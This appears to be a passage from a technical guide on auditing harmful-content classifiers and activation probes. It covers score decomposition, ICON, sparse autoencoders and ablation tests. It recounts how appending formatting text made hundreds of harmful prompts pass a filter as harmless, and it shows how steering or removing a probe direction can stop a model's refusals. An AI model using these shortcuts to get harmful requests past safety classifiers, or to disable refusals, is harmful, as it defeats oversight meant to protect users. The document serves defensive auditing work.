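5. Measure the error rates again on labelled texts that the repair didn't use.

The set needs many harmless texts if the target false positive rate is low. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, 1,000 of them will usually produce between 4 and 17 false alarms, so a moderate change in the rate is hard to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 the range is about 36 to 64, and a doubling of the rate, which would produce about 100 false alarms, would be obvious. The set also needs enough harmful texts to reveal a loss like the one in the Mistral chat model. With 400 of them, a recall of 74% has a margin of error of about four points, so a fall to 37% would be unmistakable.

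## Methods for checking what a classifier head detects

Error rates show whether a classifier works, but not what it responds to. An auditor who has the head's weights and the embeddings can also decompose individual scores, and for a linear head this decomposition is exact.

### Taking a linear score apart

Suppose an embedding is the sum of some directions d₁, d₂, … in amounts a₁, a₂, …, plus a leftover r that they don't account for. The head's score is then

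s = a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + … + w · r + b

Each direction's contribution to the score is its amount in the message times its dot product with w. The table shows this calculation for two messages, using invented numbers. Each pair of columns gives a direction's amount in the message and its contribution.

| Part | Dot product with w | Message A, amount | Message A, adds | Message B, amount | Message B, adds |
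|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gaming slang | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Politeness | −1.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Leftover | – | – | 0.1 | – | 1.6 |
| Constant b | – | – | −0.6 | – | −0.6 |
| Score | | | 1.3 | | 1.3 |

Both messages get a probability of 0.79. The auditor can explain message A's result because, without the threat, its score would be −0.5 and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass it. Message B would still score 1.1 without the threat, because nearly all of its score comes from the leftover. The three named directions don't identify what in message B raises the score.

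The leftover r, the part of an embedding that the named directions don't account for, can be small and still decide the classifier's verdict. If the named directions account for 90% of the squared length of an embedding of length 1, r has a length of √0.1 ≈ 0.32. If the head's weight vector w has a length of 5, r can change the score by as much as 1.6. An auditor should therefore report w · r for the texts in question, as well as how closely the directions reconstruct the embeddings.

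A large contribution also isn't always informative. If every post on a gaming forum contains about as much slang as message A, slang adds about 0.6 to every post's score and doesn't help distinguish between them. Comparing each contribution with its average over harmless texts corrects for this.

The equation holds for any set of directions, even random ones, because r contains whatever they leave out. The parts would therefore add up to the score even if the "threat" direction had nothing to do with threats.

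For a small neural network with max(0, ·) as its activation function, the auditor can do the same sum one input at a time, because the network behaves like a linear head for all inputs that activate the same hidden units. A random forest has no weight vector, so the method doesn't apply to it.

### Concept vectors, beards and neckties

The usual way to get a direction for a named concept is to embed examples with and without the concept. The concept vector points from the examples without it to those with it. It can be the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates the two groups, or the difference between their average embeddings.

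Concepts that often occur together get similar vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, show this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, and their vectors point in similar directions although the two look nothing alike.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an encoder adds a vector u for a beard and a vector v for a necktie, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose also that 70% of people with a beard wear a necktie and 10% of the others do, and that the same figures hold the other way round. The differences between the averages are then

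beard vector = u + 0.6v

necktie vector = v + 0.6u

The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 1.2/1.36 ≈ 0.88, although the encoder keeps the two features completely separate. A head that responds to beards and ignores neckties, with w · u = 2 and w · v = 0, has a dot product of 1.2 with the necktie vector. An auditor who tested only neckties would therefore wrongly conclude that the head uses them.

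Erogullari and colleagues train all the vectors together and add a penalty when they aren't at right angles:

loss = (how badly the vectors fit their labels) + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Here C has one concept vector per row, I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the penalty. On CelebA and a set of artificial bird pictures, the vectors ended up almost exactly at right angles and on average separated their concepts nearly as well as before. However, the vector for "pale skin" improved and the one for "young" got worse.

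To test whether the new vectors also remove a concept more cleanly, they stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on the stamp. They then added a white box to half the stamped pictures and a tenth of the rest. Removing the ordinary "timestamp" vector from the classifier's activations improved accuracy slightly on stamped pictures but clearly reduced it on clean ones. Removing the new vector worked well on both.

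The penalty assumes that the two directions are at right angles. It gives the correct answer in the beard example because u and v were at right angles to begin with. If an encoder represents threats and anger along overlapping directions because threats are usually angry, forcing the two vectors toward right angles misrepresents both.

### ICON, which measures all the concepts together

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that testing one concept at a time is the underlying mistake. Showing that a classifier can predict a concept from a layer's activations proves little, because it may be predicting a correlated concept. Their method asks how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains once all the others, and the correct label (the outcome), are taken into account. It needs a set of examples labelled for every concept, and works as follows:

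1. Rescale every coordinate of the activations and every concept to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Treat the outcome as one more concept.
2. Find a weighted sum of the coordinates and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. This is partial least squares, a standard statistical method. Subtract the pair and look for the next, until a new pair adds less than 1%.
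3. For each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Use them in that order to predict the weighted sum of coordinates, and credit each concept only with the variance that the ones before it didn't explain.
4. Express these credits as shares of the layer's total variance and add them up over all pairs.

In symbols,

importance of concept k = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H)

where ΔSSᵢₖ is the credit from step 3 for concept k in pair i, γᵢ records how strongly that pair shows up in each coordinate, and Var(H) is the layer's total variance. The importances and the unexplained share always add up to 1, so the auditor gets the size of the leftover along with the explanation.

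Step 3 is where ICON differs most from other methods. Suppose sex alone explains 40% of the variance in one of these sums, income alone explains 15%, and both together explain 42%:

| Method | Sex | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept tested alone | 40% | 15% |
| Each credited only with what the other can't explain | 27% | 2% |
| ICON, with sex ranked first | 40% | 2% |

The first method counts 13 points twice, the second assigns them to neither concept, and ICON assigns them to the stronger concept. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON's rule is a convention, because the data can't show which concept the points belong to. If a model used income rather than sex, but sex ranked higher, ICON would wrongly assign the points to sex.

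The team tested ICON on simulated pictures, where they could calculate each concept's true importance. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts, many of them irrelevant but correlated with relevant ones. They scored errors from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON.

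ICON had no advantage on the output score, where its error was 0.15, compared with 0.14 for partial R², the second method in the table above. This matters because an auditor of a classifier on a frozen encoder can analyse only the embedding and the score. Applying ICON to the embedding shows what the encoder represents, which is the same whichever head is used. To learn what the head uses, the auditor has to analyse its score, and an ordinary regression on all the concepts at once does that just as well as ICON.

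Rane and colleagues also tested a skin-cancer classifier trained on pictures without a microscope's round border. In the test set, they added the border only to melanoma pictures, increasing the share that had it until the correlation between border and melanoma reached 0.94. ICON assigned the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12%, although the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. When the team trained classifiers on pictures with the border, ICON's figure for the output rose as high as 43%.

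In another experiment, a network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. The team retrained the network on a smaller sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, though the smaller sample size may explain part of the fall.

ICON can identify only concepts on the list, and it detects only linear relationships. It is also observational, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with separate tests.

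### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

The sparse autoencoder, which Fomin used to look for shortcuts in prompt classifiers, needs no list of concepts because it learns its own dictionary of directions, or features. For an embedding z it computes the amounts a and the reconstruction ẑ:

a = max(0, Wz + c)

ẑ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

Training adjusts W, c, e and all the directions dⱼ to minimise the average of

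‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions. A larger λ gives fewer active directions and a larger leftover, z − ẑ. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest amounts.

To name a feature, researchers read the texts in which its amount is highest, or have a language model summarise them. With a linear head, each feature contributes aⱼ(w · dⱼ) to the score, as in the first table.

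Before 2025, much interpretability research relied on sparse autoencoders. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic described an early application to safety in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), which they presented as preliminary work. They trained logistic regressions on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. Some regressions used raw activations from the middle layer of a language model, and others used sparse autoencoder features.

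One of the features with a large weight toward "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as the length of a text, rather than to anything about biology. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones, so the head had learned a shortcut from how the data was generated.

The team then made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts by adding text that activated the feature. Nearly all of the 900 new prompts passed as harmless. The head on raw activations made the same mistake, so it had learned the same shortcut, although inspecting its weights would not have revealed this. The team also looked for misleading phrases by examining the raw coordinates with the largest weights, but the phrases they found had far less effect.

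The head trained on features also did better on unfamiliar input, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations on prompts translated into other languages and encodings. Decision trees also did better on features than on raw activations, though worse than logistic regression. But a head trained only on the part of the activations that the features fail to reconstruct performed about as well as the others. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the penalty makes the feature amounts too small, which leaves a trace of every feature in the unreconstructed part. Whatever the cause, a list of active features can't fully describe what a head trained on raw activations uses.

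### Penalising a head for using the wrong features

If an auditor can list the features that a head shouldn't use, the builder can train the head to avoid them. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which 20 could be active at once, on a middle layer of the language model Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini summarised the ten texts that activated each feature most and rated its relevance to the task. The team labelled a feature "unintended" if it had a clear meaning that was not strongly relevant. They then subtracted the unintended features from each embedding and trained a logistic regression to minimise

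(ordinary training loss) + β Σⱼ |w · dⱼ|

where the sum runs over the unintended features. The penalty pushes w toward right angles with all of them.

The team trained the head on Anthropic's published conversations and tested it on ToxicChat, the set of messages from real chatbot users on which NVIDIA's forest did badly. F1 rose from 40.99 to 50.38, while the best standard method for preventing overfitting reached 44.79. Accuracy in predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer rose from 69.01% to 72.44%.

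Without the penalty, F1 on ToxicChat was 40.78, no better than at the start. Subtracting the features from the embeddings therefore did not help on its own, and the gain came from the penalty on the weights, w. It is less clear whether the gain depends on what the features mean, because penalising enough directions of any kind restrains w. Penalising the same number of random directions would show how much of the gain comes from this general effect.

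The ToxicChat figures also don't fit together. Wu and colleagues give an accuracy of 75.62% and say that 7.33% of the messages are toxic. Even if the head had caught every toxic message, F1 for the toxic class could then be at most

2(7.33) / (2(7.33) + 24.38) ≈ 0.38

The published 50.38 must be based on a different definition or a different mix of messages. Accuracy rose nine points from 66.62%, but a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 92.67%.

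### Stable embeddings with unstable features

An encoder can look robust even when its embeddings lose the features that a classifier head uses. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal et al., ICML 2026) used sparse autoencoders to audit seven frozen audio encoders on recordings corrupted in controlled ways. The embeddings of Whisper-S, a speech encoder, kept nearly the same direction under corruption, but the features that mattered to the classifier stopped being active, and Whisper-S's scores fell more than those of any other encoder.

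Cosine similarity compares whole embeddings, but a head's score depends on the embedding z only through w · z, where w is the head's weight vector. If a corrupted recording has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, the change at right angles to the original embedding is still about 0.2 times the embedding's length. If the embedding has length 1 and w has length 10, that change can move the score by about 2. An auditor who wants to know whether a head will still work on noisy input should therefore track w · z, or the amounts of the features that contribute most to it.

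In CLAP-HTSAT, which is trained on sounds and their descriptions, about eight features on average carried the evidence for a label. In speech encoders, the evidence was spread over larger sets of features that each responded to several things. A head that depends on fewer features is easier to audit but may also be easier to disrupt.

Batra and colleagues trained a related kind of network, the transcoder, to predict one layer's activations from those of the layer before. The best transcoder explained 99.8% of the variance. Across all the transitions they measured, however, the correlation between explained variance and how cleanly the features matched single classes was only 0.123, so accurate reconstruction is almost no guide to interpretability.

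In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the same kind of encoder. They trained autoencoders on every layer of Whisper and of another speech model, HuBERT. More than half of the features reappeared when they restarted training from different random values, but the rest depended on the random start. Adjusting features reduced Whisper's false detections of speech by 70%, with hardly any increase in transcription errors. Erasing a single concept, however, required removing 19% to 27% of the features, so an auditor who deletes one feature for "shouting" can't assume that the concept is gone.

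### The case against sparse autoencoders

Features can depend on the random start because the training goal doesn't determine a unique dictionary, as explained in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a song that mocks rival schools of interpretability research. For example, the penalty is the same whether a concept uses one direction in an amount of 1 or two copies of that direction in amounts of 0.5 each. Autoencoders with equally good scores can therefore lead to different explanations of the same head.

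Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many true directions sparse autoencoders recover. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and most were rare. They then trained four types of autoencoder and set each to the correct number of directions and the correct number active at a time. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and BatchTopK, another of the four types, recovered three of the 3,200.

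An autoencoder's bias toward common directions is a serious weakness for auditing safety classifiers, because the harms they are meant to detect are rare. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have no direction for these harms, and their contribution would then fall into the unexplained remainder. Bricken and colleagues added biology text to their autoencoder's training data and found that this improved their classifiers on all but one dataset.

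Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version, they fixed all the directions at random values and trained only the other parameters. In another, they trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on predicting a concept from a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts by changing features.

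The second version still leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8 times that starting point plus 0.6 times any new direction at right angles to it, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature. Still, if an autoencoder with such constraints scores as well as an unconstrained one, the scores don't prove that the unconstrained one found the model's own concepts. Anyone who uses features to explain a head can run the same check by repeating the explanation with a partly random dictionary.

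The most influential criticism came from Google DeepMind in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether features help a probe recognise harmful requests under unfamiliar conditions. They trained probes on a layer of Gemma 2 9B, using harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some prompts contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. They then tested the probes on other datasets, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks.

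An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this test. Probes on about 20 features scored almost perfectly on held-out prompts similar to the training prompts, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the reverse, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for shortcuts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Training linear probes on the original autoencoder's reconstruction ẑ instead of the activations lowered AUC by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The part of the activations missing from the reconstruction therefore contained information that hardly affected performance on familiar prompts but mattered more on unfamiliar ones. An auditor who checked the reconstruction only on familiar data would have missed the problem.

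After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team moved most of its effort to other research. Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the practical obstacles in security research. In *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, they applied autoencoders to classifiers for hate speech and deepfakes and obtained meaningful concepts, but concluded that several problems need solving before the method is useful in such settings.

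### What defenders can reply

Smith and colleagues don't call the method useless. Using the autoencoder's features, they found that a probe could separate their two training sets by question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent result. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. However, they cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found similar flaws just by looking at the texts with the highest probe scores, which takes far fewer resources.

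This suggests using features to find suspicious patterns and another method to confirm them. A dictionary that captures only a tenth of the true directions can still expose a shortcut if the shortcut is common, as shortcuts in synthetic data usually are. However, it can't rule out that the head relies on a particular pattern.

Several of the negative results also depend on the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders did much better than the others in the artificial test with known directions. Researchers still disagree about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding features to its activations. *Methodological disaster zone* was prompted by a paper whose title includes the claim that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. That paper was a reply to AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders had lost to such baselines.

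### What each intervention proves

A decomposition describes a score, and an auditor can test that description with an intervention, which means changing something. With a frozen encoder and a separate head, the auditor can intervene at three points, each to answer a different question.

| Intervention | If the result changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction from the embedding, keep the head | The head depends on that direction | The head ignores it, though the encoder may represent it |
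| Edit the text or image and embed it again | The encoder registers the edit and the head uses part of the change | The encoder missed the edit, or the head ignores it |
| Remove the direction and train a new head | The encoder kept useful information there that isn't available elsewhere | Other directions can supply the same information |

For a linear head with weights w, removing a direction d of length 1 from an embedding z changes the score by −(z · d)(w · d), so the effect can be calculated without an experiment. Setting the amount of d to its average is better than setting it to zero, because zero may be unusual and would shift every score. As with any edit to an embedding, the result doesn't show what d means, and the edited embedding may not correspond to any text a person could write.

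Editing the input avoids this last problem because the encoder processes a real text. If the score doesn't move, the auditor can compare the two embeddings to find out why. If they are nearly identical, the encoder has lost the distinction. If they differ but w · (z′ − z) is close to zero, the embeddings preserve the distinction but the head doesn't use it. The main weakness of this method is that the edit may change more than the auditor intended.

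Removing directions can also show that they were harming the classifier. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in frozen image classifiers without using shortcut labels. They split the activations for each class into ten directions. For each misclassified image, they nudged the activations toward the correct answer and noted which directions appeared or disappeared. They suspected a direction of being a shortcut if it appeared when they corrected images where the classifier had missed the class, and disappeared when they corrected images where it had wrongly predicted the class.

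Suppressing the most suspect directions, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and by up to 10.4 points on a CelebA hair-colour test. The improvement shows that these directions had been causing errors, regardless of how they were named. On CelebA, they only loosely matched gender, the known shortcut. The method requires non-negative activations, which many text and image embeddings don't have.

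### Features that look separate but interfere

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a feature that is active for only one concept, such as anger, changes only that concept. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and trained autoencoders on the activations of two language models. The features looked well separated by correlation, since most predicted a single concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance.

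The team then turned up the strongest feature for each concept and measured the effect on all the concepts in the model's final layer. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. With one common type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, this ratio averaged 0.25, so the side effects together were about four times as large as the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "science", so a typical single side effect was about half as large as the intended one. TopK autoencoders averaged 0.45, and some individual features had much higher ratios.

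Each feature affected several concepts, and only measuring all of them revealed this. Interactions between features weren't the cause. When the team turned up two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. An interaction test like the one for toxicity classifiers would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The features that best detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output, which may be part of the explanation. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the two. That finding is also a reply to the criticism, since choosing features by their effect on the output may work better. Mueller and colleagues caution that their sentences came from a simple grammar and covered only four concepts.

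The finding applies less directly to a head on the final embedding of a separate encoder. No further layers process that embedding, so changing a feature by t changes a linear score by exactly t(w · d). Side effects matter only if the auditor wants to know what else the feature represents. They matter more for activation probes, because the guarded model keeps computing with the changed activations.

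### The necessity check

An activation probe's direction can detect a behaviour, such as a refusal. Adding or subtracting the direction can steer the model, making the behaviour more or less common, and removing it can stop the behaviour. A necessity check proposed in 2026 requires the removal test, because a direction can pass the detection and steering tests without being the one the model uses.

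A small example shows how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

first = h + n

second = n

Here h is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and n is variation unrelated to harm. The model refuses when the first coordinate is above 0.4. The best detector has direction (1, −1), so it subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels n and leaves exactly h.

A harmful prompt with n = 0 has the activation (1, 0), and the model refuses when the first coordinate is above 0.4. Subtracting the detector's direction lowers that coordinate and stops the refusal once the amount passes 0.6, so steering works. But removing the direction completely leaves (0.5, 0.5), and the model still refuses. Half of the signal remains even though the detector is perfect, because the detector's direction partly reflects the noise it cancels.

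In this example, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations is (1, 0), and removing that direction stops the refusal. But this method fails in other cases. Suppose the harmful training prompts were also more casual, so the averages differ by 1 on harm and 2 on style. Removing the direction (1, 2) from the activation of a harmful but formal prompt, (1, 0), leaves 0.8 of the harm coordinate. An auditor can't know in advance which method gives the direction the model uses, so the auditor has to try both.

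The auditor removes the direction at every token while the model answers a set of prompts, then compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the removal. The sample has to be large enough, since with 100 separate prompts in each condition, a fall in refusals from 90% to 84% could easily be chance. The auditor should also remove random directions and measure unrelated behaviours, because general damage to a model can also stop it from refusing.

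Removing w from every activation tests the claim that the probe reads the signal the model acts on. If a probe passes this check, along with the controls, that is good evidence for the claim. Failure is weaker evidence against it, because later layers can rebuild the signal from other directions after it is removed. The check can't show whether the probe is a good detector, because removing w always makes w · z zero and gives every input the score b. A probe that fails may still catch every harmful prompt in the test set.
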